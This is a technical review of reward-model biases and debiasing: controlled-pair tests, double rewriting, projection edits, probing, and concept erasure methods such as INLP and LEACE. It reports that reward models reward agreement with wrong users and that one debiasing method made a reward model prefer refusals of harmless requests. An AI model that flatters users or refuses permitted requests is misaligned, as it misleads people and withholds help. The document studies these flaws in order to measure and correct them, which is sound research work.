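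A test of politeness has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to incorrect responses only, which lowered a reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. An edit that made the model penalize politeness would also have passed. The test needed a second set of pairs with the polite phrases added to the correct responses instead.

### What patterning changed

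Wang and colleagues report results on all three splits for patterning, their method of reweighting the training pairs and retraining. The figures are percentages before and after patterning, averaged over five training runs.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
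| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Overall, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, which narrowed the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Style therefore influenced the scores much less, but the reward model did not get better at judging content. Wang and colleagues had aimed for a modest improvement on Normal pairs, and accuracy there fell by 1.5 points.

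Results differ widely between domains, which the overall row doesn't show. On code, the gap is unchanged at 44 points, and accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, is close to chance. On chat, the gap has closed, but Easy and Hard accuracy are both about 66%, compared with 74% on Normal pairs. This pattern resembles the last row of the toy table, in which style still affects the scores but in opposite directions on different prompts. Some of the shortfall may also occur because a summary can omit the sentence that contained the error.

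On harmless requests that the model should answer, patterning overcorrected. Hard accuracy ended 37 points above Easy accuracy, and Normal accuracy dropped by 17 points. The wrong response to these requests is a refusal, which is usually short, so a reward model that has learned to score long responses lower tends to favour it. Patterning caused the problem by reducing the weight of 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. When Wang and colleagues restored these pairs to their ordinary weight, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy pairs and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal pairs, while the overall gain on Hard pairs held at 14.6.

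The evaluation is also circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they computed the weights from losses on RM-Bench and then measured success on RM-Bench. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, but they had consulted that benchmark too when choosing the settings. A second version, with separate targets for each domain, did better on RM-Bench overall (up 1.7 points, with Hard up 10.2 and Easy down only 5.6) and worse on RewardBench 2 (down 4.3), which looks like some overfitting to RM-Bench. The general pattern is probably real, however, because SteerRM produced a milder version of it with features chosen from separate data.

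### When the rewrite changes more than the cue

Controlled pairs usually come from a language model that rewrites responses, and language models rarely change only what the instruction mentions. In RM-Bench's chat prompts, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the concise ones can't contain the same information. Answers in the same style can also differ in length. The detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens, so a reward model that penalizes length has a slight advantage even on Normal pairs.

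Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE* using a cue that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review so that its first letter switched between vowel and consonant, changing nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6, and its rewrite, beginning with "Great", scored −5.6. A tester comparing the two would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, even though the rewrite also corrected the typos.

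Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrites the rewrite so that it starts with a vowel again, and the tester compares the two rewritten versions:

effect of the cue = score(rewritten without the cue, then with it again) − score(rewritten without the cue).

For this review, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Both versions have been through GPT-4o, and neither has typos. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. The single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more, and so did the estimate from comparing the original reviews that start with a vowel to those that don't.

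Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate under two conditions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the cue, and their effect on the score must simply add to the cue's effect. Correcting typos plausibly meets both conditions. Changing length is less likely to, because shortening an answer discards details and lengthening it again means inventing some. The method is still a clear improvement on a single rewrite, and it is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

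Double rewriting also changes the assessment of OffsetBias, a reward model that NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. On RM-Bench, OffsetBias scores 50.2% on Hard pairs, compared with 43.3% for FsfairX, and 84.6% on Easy pairs, compared with 86.5%. Using double rewriting, Reber and colleagues found that OffsetBias improved less on length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests, and that it may penalize complexity instead. Double rewriting generally produced much smaller estimates of length bias for the reward models they tested, because longer answers in ordinary data also differ from shorter ones in many other ways.

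Even a perfect pair doesn't show how often the reward model should prefer the version with the cue. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used human judgements as the reference. They varied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness by double rewriting, and collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per cue. The reward models they tested preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A 50% preference is therefore the wrong target for a cue that people find useful, although human judgements can contain the same bias the test is meant to detect.

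### Overcorrection

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove all five biases by fine-tuning. They took training pairs in which neither response had the cue and rewrote the rejected response to add it. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Before fine-tuning, the models had favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. There was no excess to remove, so fine-tuning lowered both rates, leaving them below the human ones.

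The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues detects overcorrection for length. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each school mathematics problem in the GSM8K dataset 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct answer to 477 words on average. They compared the incorrect answer in each triplet with the concise correct answer and, separately, with the wordy one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer won, before and after they projected the length direction out of the last layer.

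| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |

All the models except the older DeBERTa penalize wordy answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B penalizes them most. The projection helps three of these four a good deal, but the 2.1-point gain for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant.

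Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B favour the concise answer on the mathematics triplets, but RM-Bench suggests that they don't prefer short answers in general. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 8B model scores 91.9% on Easy pairs, 85.7% on Normal pairs and 70.1% on Hard pairs, and that the 0.6B model scores 90.3%, 78.0% and 54.8%. Both models still favour the more elaborate answer there. The results are compatible because the tests add length in different ways. RM-Bench compares a summary with a full answer and sometimes adds formatting, whereas Fein and colleagues lengthen an answer that was already complete. A reward model can favour the first kind of added length and penalize the second, so a single number can't describe its length bias.

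The wordy answers are also the only ones in the triplets that have been through the rewriting model, so some of the apparent penalty for wordiness may be for clumsy or mistaken additions. The projection's success on the triplets can't rule this out, because it uses a direction built from the same kind of rewrites. Rewriting the wordy answers again to make them concise would help separate the effect of wordiness from the effect of rewriting.

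### Removing agreement with the user

Overcorrection for length is a matter of degree, so a weaker or better-targeted edit could in principle fix it. Agreement with the user is a harder case. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to a question and recorded how often the reward model gave the suggested answer the top score. Agreeing with a wrong user is a failure if the model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, but agreeing with a correct user helps if the model had ranked a wrong answer first.

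Projecting out the direction for agreement reduced agreement with correct users in 18 of 20 cases, across five reward models and four sets of questions. It reduced agreement with wrong users in 17 of the 20, though usually by less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, and its agreement with correct users fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. The worst outcome was for the same model on GSM8K, where it came to agree far less with correct users and more with wrong ones.

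Suppose the reward model gives a fixed credit c to any answer that repeats the user's suggestion, and that without a suggestion it prefers the correct answer by a margin m. A wrong suggestion then wins if c is greater than m. If the model instead prefers a wrong answer by the same margin, a correct suggestion wins under the same condition. Lowering c therefore reduces agreement with both wrong and correct suggestions, and the developer can only choose how much agreement with correct suggestions to give up.

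To do better, the credit would have to depend on whether the user is right. But the help matters most on questions that the reward model gets wrong by itself, and on those it is a poor judge of whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the last layer to distinguish agreement with wrong users from agreement with correct users. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling wordy answers from concise ones. A linear reward head can treat the two kinds of agreement differently only if some direction separates them, and most of these models have hardly any such direction.

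A fixed credit doesn't explain why agreement with wrong users rose on GSM8K. The removed direction must have carried something besides agreement, plausibly some of the information the model used to recognize correct answers. Without tests on both correct and wrong users, the edit might have looked like a modest success on the other three sets of questions.

### What a pass establishes

A reward model passes on controlled pairs if its accuracy is about the same whichever response has the cue, and if its accuracy on matched pairs has not dropped. Passing shows that its scores on these pairs depend less on the cue. The result may not carry over even to another way of making answers longer, as the Skywork models show. Passing also gives some indication of what a policy will learn. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench accuracy with the performance of policies trained on four reward models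 and found a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench, though with so few models neither figure is statistically significant. Passing does not show whether the network still encodes the cue, because an edit to the reward head can change every score without changing the representation.

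## Probing for the cue after debiasing: lessons from word embeddings and language models

A tester trains a probe on a debiased reward model's representation to find out whether it still encodes a cue. Researchers working on gender bias in language technology faced the same problem several years earlier. Their debiasing method had an exact guarantee, but a simple classifier could still recover most of the gender information from its output.

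### Removing gender from word embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, learned from which words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can express relations. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. Vector arithmetic completed "man is to king as woman is to …" with "queen", and the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

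They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference vector for each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single direction g explained most of their variance. They called g the gender direction and used it to define the direct bias of a set of words that ought to be neutral:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)| over the words w.

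The measure was 0.08 for 327 occupations. An occupation's position between "she" and "he" also correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was (rank correlation 0.51).

Their remedy, hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralizing subtracts the component along g from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescales the result to length one. Equalizing adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that any neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both. Apart from the rescaling, neutralizing is the same projection that Fein and colleagues later applied to the last layer of reward models. Neutralizing makes the direct bias of the neutralized words zero, whatever the original embedding.

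Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarity between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of the three is gendered by definition. They called this indirect bias and estimated that gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After hard debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most associated with "softball", but "bookkeeper" still was.

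### What a classifier could still recover

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that nobody had measured how widespread indirect bias was before and after debiasing. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains an embedding from scratch so that gender information collects in the last coordinate, which a user can delete. They set aside words gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their projection on the he–she direction before debiasing. They then tested in three ways whether those labels could be recovered from the debiased vectors.

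- They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had an algorithm (k-means) sort the vectors into two clusters, without showing it the labels. The accuracy is how well the clusters match the labels.
- For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had been male-biased, and correlated this share with the word's own original bias.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

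| Test | Google News embedding, before → after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Chance is 50% for both accuracies, so most of the information had survived. In both debiased embeddings, female names were also still closer to words for family and the arts, and male names to words for careers, mathematics and science.

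The reason lies in how little the projection does to the similarity between two words. Write each vector as its component along g plus a remainder. For two words v and w of length one,

v·w = (v·g)(w·g) + (remainder of v)·(remainder of w).

Neutralizing deletes the first product and leaves the second. If two occupations each have the average cosine of 0.08 with g, the deleted term is 0.0064, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.5 between two words in an analogy. The term is larger for strongly gendered words such as "receptionist" and "softball", but most pairs stay about as close as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Anyone who knows the original bias of a few of those neighbours can guess that of "nurse".

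Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worried that a program that screens CVs could learn from biased hiring data to prefer one group of stereotyped words over another, even if its input contained no explicitly gendered words.

Some of what the classifier recovered is ordinary meaning that correlates with gender. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp", so a classifier that separated clothing and family from sport would score well. An embedding ought to keep that distinction. The CV program could still exploit it, but no method could remove every trace of gender without damaging the embedding. Probing reward models has the same weakness, because a probe for length will also pick up how much information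 an answer contains.

### Does adversarial debiasing do better?

In a footnote, Gonen and Goldberg predicted that adversarial debiasing would fare no better, but they didn't test it. In this method, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict a word's gender projection from its vector, while the embedding is trained to make that prediction fail. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, compared it with hard debiasing on a very small scale, using an embedding of 1,312 words trained on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy from 99.4% to 88.9%, and adversarial debiasing lowered it to 66%. The neighbour correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.693 with hard debiasing and to 0.431 with adversarial debiasing.

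This is some evidence against the prediction. However, Kenna did not run the classifier test, and clustering is a poor substitute for it. K-means finds the largest split in the data, so gender could be perfectly decodable and still not show up in the clusters. In Gonen and Goldberg's results, for example, GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on clustering but worse on the classifier. Kenna also did not check whether the retrained embedding was still useful for other tasks, and a method that scrambled all the vectors would have passed both tests.

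Li and colleagues' information-theoretic method also trains the reward model against a small classifier. That classifier's failure at the end of training is weak evidence that the cue is gone, because the reward model has adapted to the classifier. Another classifier, trained from scratch on the finished model, might succeed.

### When better predictions come with a more accessible cue

Gonen and Goldberg studied fixed word vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied the same question in networks trained for a task. Their main task was natural language inference, where a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the standard datasets tend to predict "implies" when the first sentence contains every word of the second. This shortcut fails on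 "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

The debiasing methods they studied all use a weak model that learns the shortcut, and then train the main model to concentrate on examples where the shortcut fails. One of them, debiased focal loss, weights each training example by

(1 − probability the weak model gives to the right answer)^γ.

With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model assigns 90% probability to the correct label, and 0.64 if it assigns 20%.

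Mendelson and Belinkov then froze each trained network and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the words overlapped. Because a probe can reach high accuracy merely by memorizing, they also measured compression, which is based on the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels. The labels are sent in batches, and a probe trained on the earlier batches is used to encode each new one, so the faster the probe learns, the fewer bits are needed. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with it. A value of 1 means the probe did not help, and higher values mean the cue is easier to extract.

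On MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, a BERT model trained without debiasing got 38.9% of the difficult overlapping pairs right. The eight debiased models got between 53% and 75%, so debiasing worked. Yet compression rose from 3.2 to 3.6–4.9, and probe accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91–94%. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further.

The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two debiased models improved on the difficult pairs while their compression fell below that of the ordinary model. In six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, better predictions correlated with easier extraction, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. But each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none of the seven is significant at the 5% level. The evidence is firmer that debiasing rarely made the cue harder to extract.

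The training itself likely makes the network represent overlap more clearly, because detecting when the shortcut applies helps it answer correctly on the examples where the shortcut fails. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation. Similarly, a reward model trained mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer wins might stop giving longer answers higher scores while representing length more clearly.

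### Retraining the last layer

If a cue remains in a model's representation, training a new last layer can bring it back into the output. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, with a linear classifier on top, to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. To debias it, they either scrubbed names and gendered words from the training biographies or balanced the number of men and women in each occupation by discarding examples (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling).

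For each occupation, they calculated the gap between the share of women and the share of men that the model classified correctly. One of their bias measures is the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation. They then froze RoBERTa, retrained only the classifier on the original unbalanced data, and measured the correlation again.

| Debiasing method | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
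|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Subsampling had looked by far the most successful method, but most of its effect vanished when the classifier was retrained. The compression figure was some indication of this, since it was hardly lower than with no debiasing. A further experiment kept RoBERTa frozen and trained only the classifier on the subsampled data. Bias on the same measure was just 0.15, although the representation had not changed. Editing only a reward model's head is the same kind of intervention.

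The bias did not return on every measure. Orgad and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which compares how often a predicted occupation is right for women and for men. Retraining raised this bias only from 1.22 to 1.32 in the subsampled model, compared with 9.70 in the retrained model without debiasing. Debiasing held up better on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding training sentences with the genders swapped lowered the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 3.7.

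Compression was only a rough predictor of bias. For occupations, it explained 5% of the variation in the bias measure before retraining and 30% after. Orgad and colleagues therefore do not share Gonen and Goldberg's view that such debiasing methods are untrustworthy, and recommend using them with care. The retraining test is worth running separately because a probe predicts its result only loosely.

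### Designing a probe for a reward model

A developer can learn something new from probing when the intervention changes the representation h, as activation edits, penalties during training, and new or reweighted data do. Score corrections and head edits leave h unchanged, so they don't need a probe. The projected activations h′ can also be worth probing if the developer intends to use them for anything else.

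The probe should be new, trained on frozen activations after the intervention. An old probe may fail only because the network now encodes length along a different direction.

A probe can predict response length fairly well without using any information about the response. The representation also encodes the prompt, and prompts differ in how long their answers usually are, so the probe may only be distinguishing requests for essays from factual questions. Those differences between prompts can't affect best-of-N, which compares responses to the same prompt. A better probe takes the difference between the representations of two responses to one prompt and predicts which response is longer, or by how much.

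The tester should split the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. Orgad and colleagues took a similar precaution with pronouns, testing their probe only on professions it had not seen in training. Memorization is a danger because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labels on 4,000 training examples. As a control, the tester can train a probe on shuffled labels. If it does better than 50% on held-out prompts, information is leaking from the training set into the test set, and the result for length can't be trusted either.

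Beating chance is also too weak a test. Mendelson and Belinkov ran their probes on BERT with random weights and still predicted word overlap with 59.7% accuracy. On a standard test for sentence length, compression was 3.0 for the random network and 2.2 for the pretrained one, which means length was easier to extract before any training. Finding that length is decodable from a debiased reward model therefore tells a developer very little without the same measurements for that reward model before debiasing and for the language model it was trained from.

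A reward head is linear, so a linear probe estimates what information a new head could use. A nonlinear probe, like Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, can also find information that would become usable if someone retrained more of the network. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a response is long when they match and short when they differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a small nonlinear probe can classify all four.

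Fein and colleagues ran the closest published test on reward models. They trained linear classifiers on the last layer of their five reward models to tell wordy correct answers from concise ones, removed the direction each classifier found, and then trained new classifiers. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | First classifier | New classifier after removal |
|---|---|---|
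| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.77 |

In AllenAI-Llama-8B, nearly all the linearly accessible information about length lay along one direction, but in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B a good deal remained after removing that direction. For hedging, the second classifier scored close to chance on every model, between 0.52 and 0.56. These results are more encouraging than those for word embeddings. However, the test removed the classifier's own direction, whereas the debiasing edit removes a difference of averages, so the figures don't directly describe the edited models. The test is also linear, and it uses answers that differ greatly in length, which makes length unusually easy to detect.

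### Refitting the reward head

Orgad and colleagues' retraining test is simple to adapt to a reward model. The tester freezes everything below the head, trains a new head on ordinary preference data, and repeats the controlled-pair tests. A limited search of arXiv found no published test of this kind on a debiased reward model.

For some interventions the outcome follows from the mathematics. With a linear head, the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is

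−log σ(w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)),

which is a convex function of the weights w. With a small penalty on large weights, it has a single minimum, and training ends there whatever the starting point. An edited head and an unedited one on the same frozen representation will therefore become the same head once refitted on the same data. If the original preference for length came from data like these, it will come back in full.

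The test is informative when the representation has changed, or when the developer keeps a projection and refits the head on h′. Suppose the representation contains length ℓ and paragraph count m, and the original head used only ℓ. Projecting out ℓ makes the score independent of length. But long answers tend to have more paragraphs, and annotators preferred long answers more often than not, so a refitted head will probably give m a positive weight.

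The unedited reward model needs a new head too, trained on the same data, to show how much dependence those data produce on their own. The tester can then express the result as a share:

share restored = (edited model after refitting − edited model before) / (unedited model after refitting − edited model before),

where each term is the measured dependence on the cue. Applied to Orgad and colleagues' figures, this gives 83% for subsampling on the occupation task and 36% for swapped genders on the pronoun task.

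Tests for dependence on length should hold quality fixed, for example by comparing concise and wordy versions of the same correct answer. Longer answers in ordinary preference data are often better, so a refitted head will regain some association between length and reward even if it rewards only quality.

How much a bad result on the refitting test matters depends on the developer's plans. If the reward model stays frozen while a policy trains against it, only the current head affects the policy, so what another head might do is irrelevant. The result matters if the developer updates the reward model with fresh preference data between rounds of training, or passes the network to someone who will build another reward model on it. Both would refit a head, as the test does, but without checking whether it uses the cue.

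### Presence and use

The main objection to probing is that information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that bias measured in word embeddings does not correlate with bias in the systems built on them. Some cues also have to be present, because a model that could not detect the word "not" would be useless for inference. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that a more extractable cue is not necessarily bad.

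A probe only reads a network's activations, so it cannot show whether the network uses a cue. Testing that requires changing the activations. Amnesic probing, introduced in 2021, removes a property from the activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether its behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) sets out the steps and controls by testing whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

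A probe first identified parts of speech from BERT's representations with 90% accuracy, confirming that the information was present. The experimenters then projected out 45 directions, one for each part of speech, computed from differences between class averages. The probe's accuracy fell to 17%, close to the 13% it would get by always guessing the most common class. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 65%.

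That drop could have come from general damage, so they also removed 45 random directions, and accuracy stayed at 94%. They then gave the altered model the correct part-of-speech labels as an extra input and trained it to use them. This brought accuracy back to about 97%, so the loss came mostly from the missing part-of-speech information.

INLP, an older method that removes directions one after another, had to remove 765 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 15%. In the control, removing 765 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 5%, so we can't tell from the INLP result whether BERT uses parts of speech.

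To test whether a reward model uses the direction a probe has found, the tester removes that direction at some layer and measures the difference in reward between a wordy and a concise version of the same answer. The tester then checks whether this difference shrinks by more than it does when random directions are removed. At the last layer no experiment is necessary, because removing a direction p changes the score by exactly (w·p)(p·h). If w·p is zero, as it is after a full-strength projection, the head doesn't use that direction. A fresh probe may still find another direction p₂ that predicts length, so the tester also checks whether w·p₂ is zero. In a representation with 4,096 entries, a random direction of length one typically has a dot product with w of about 1/64 of w's length, so a value of that size is about what chance would produce.

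When Shinoda and colleagues suppressed the neurons of FsfairX that they had chosen for their correlation with length and other cues, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.0%. The LOESS correction had already shown that the reward model uses length, so the dependence must run largely through other neurons. Correlation with a cue was therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered, and the negative result for the suppressed neurons did not rule out dependence through others.

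The case for leaving length information in the network is strongest when the user has set a limit, such as fifty words. Even then, length need not be decodable at the last layer, because an earlier layer could compare it with the limit and pass on only whether the answer complied. But erasing length from the early layers would remove the model's legitimate ability to check the limit along with its length bias.

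Controlled pairs can test for this. The tester writes two equally good answers to a question, one 45 words long and the other 120. The reward model scores both answers twice, once with a 50-word limit in the prompt and once without. The short answer should score clearly higher under the limit, and the two should score about equally without it. A reward model that passes both tests must have information about length at some layer, so finding that information with a probe is not evidence that a bias remains.

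## Erasing the cue from the representation: what the guarantees cover

A reward head refitted on new preference data can learn to reward length if the representation still encodes it. Concept erasure aims to prevent this by editing the representation so that no probe of a given kind, and therefore no head of that kind, can pick up the cue. If the developer keeps the current linear head, editing the last layer achieves nothing that editing the head could not. Erasure is therefore worth doing only if someone will train a new head or if the edit is in an earlier layer. Some erasure methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only under specific conditions.

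### Removing one direction at a time

The best-known early method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP starts from a set of representations with labels for the cue, such as "long" and "short", and proceeds in steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from h. Its weights form a vector u.
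2. Remove from every h its component along u, which leaves this classifier with nothing to use.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it beats chance, go back to step 2 with its weights, and otherwise stop.

The developer then applies all the projections, in order, to the representation of any new response.

One projection is often not enough to remove the cue. Suppose that long responses average 1 higher than short ones on each of two independent entries of h. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The best linear classifier gives the first entry four times the weight because it is less noisy, so u = (1, 0.25). Removing u leaves only the direction (−0.25, 1), along which the averages of long and short responses still differ by 0.73. If the entries are normally distributed within each group, the best linear classifier has an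 AUC of 0.79 before the projection and 0.60 after it. INLP therefore needs a second projection, which leaves nothing of h in this two-dimensional example.

Removing (1, 1), the direction in which the averages differ, would have been better because it makes the two averages coincide in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this method, called mean projection, on gender in word embeddings. One mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of associations between groups of words. Fein and colleagues used the same kind of projection to remove a difference of averages from reward models.

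### When no linear probe can succeed

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why mean projection works. Let z be 1 for responses with the cue and 0 for the rest. A linear probe computes b + u·h, and a convex loss, such as the logistic loss common in probing, measures its errors. The theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

- Whichever convex loss one chooses, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
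- The average representation is the same with the cue as without it.
- Every entry of h has zero covariance with z.

If the average representation is the same with and without the cue, no linear probe can predict the cue better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss. The probe's average output is b + u·m₁ in the group with the cue and b + u·m₀ in the group without it, where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average representations. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at that group's average output (Jensen's inequality). When m₁ = m₀, both average outputs are the same number, so guessing that number every time does at least as well as the probe.

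The converse follows from the logistic loss. The best constant guess gives every response the probability p, the share of responses that have the cue, and corresponds to a probe with u = 0. At that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to u is

E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h, z) = −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

If the averages differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small change to u produces a probe that beats the constant guess. The equation also shows that the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

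A linear reward head is also a linear function of h, so if the two groups have the same average h, every linear head gives them the same average reward. BiasReducer edits the head, and achieves zero covariance with its estimated cue only for that head. But equal average reward is wrong if responses with the cue really are better on average, as long answers often are, and no new linear head could then give them a higher average reward.

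Fein and colleagues did not probe their reward models' representations after the difference-of-means edit. But the edit makes the averages equal on the examples they used to compute the direction, so the theorem implies that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on those examples.

The guarantee is narrower for a numerical cue such as length in tokens, because Belrose and colleagues extend it only to linear regression with squared error. For example, an entry of h that is low for medium-length responses and equally high for short and long ones can have zero covariance with length, but a linear probe could still use it to identify the medium-length responses.

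### The smallest edit that works

Many edits satisfy the theorem, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that satisfies it while changing the representations least, in mean squared distance. For a cue that is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · [a·(h − m)] / (a·c), where c = Cov(h, z) and a = Σ⁻¹c.

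Here m is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix of h. The vector a is the direction that best predicts the cue by linear regression, so the term in square brackets measures how strongly h indicates the cue. LEACE subtracts a matching amount along c, the direction in which the averages differ. For a concept with several classes, the general formula rescales the data to give all directions equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with the labels, then reverses the rescaling.

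In the two-entry example, c points along (1, 1) and a along (1, 0.25). LEACE subtracts 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₂ from each entry, and mean projection subtracts 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the entries measured from their averages. Both edits give long and short responses the same average. If half the responses are long, the mean squared change is 2.1 with LEACE and 3.0 with mean projection, because mean projection gives more weight to the noise in the second entry.

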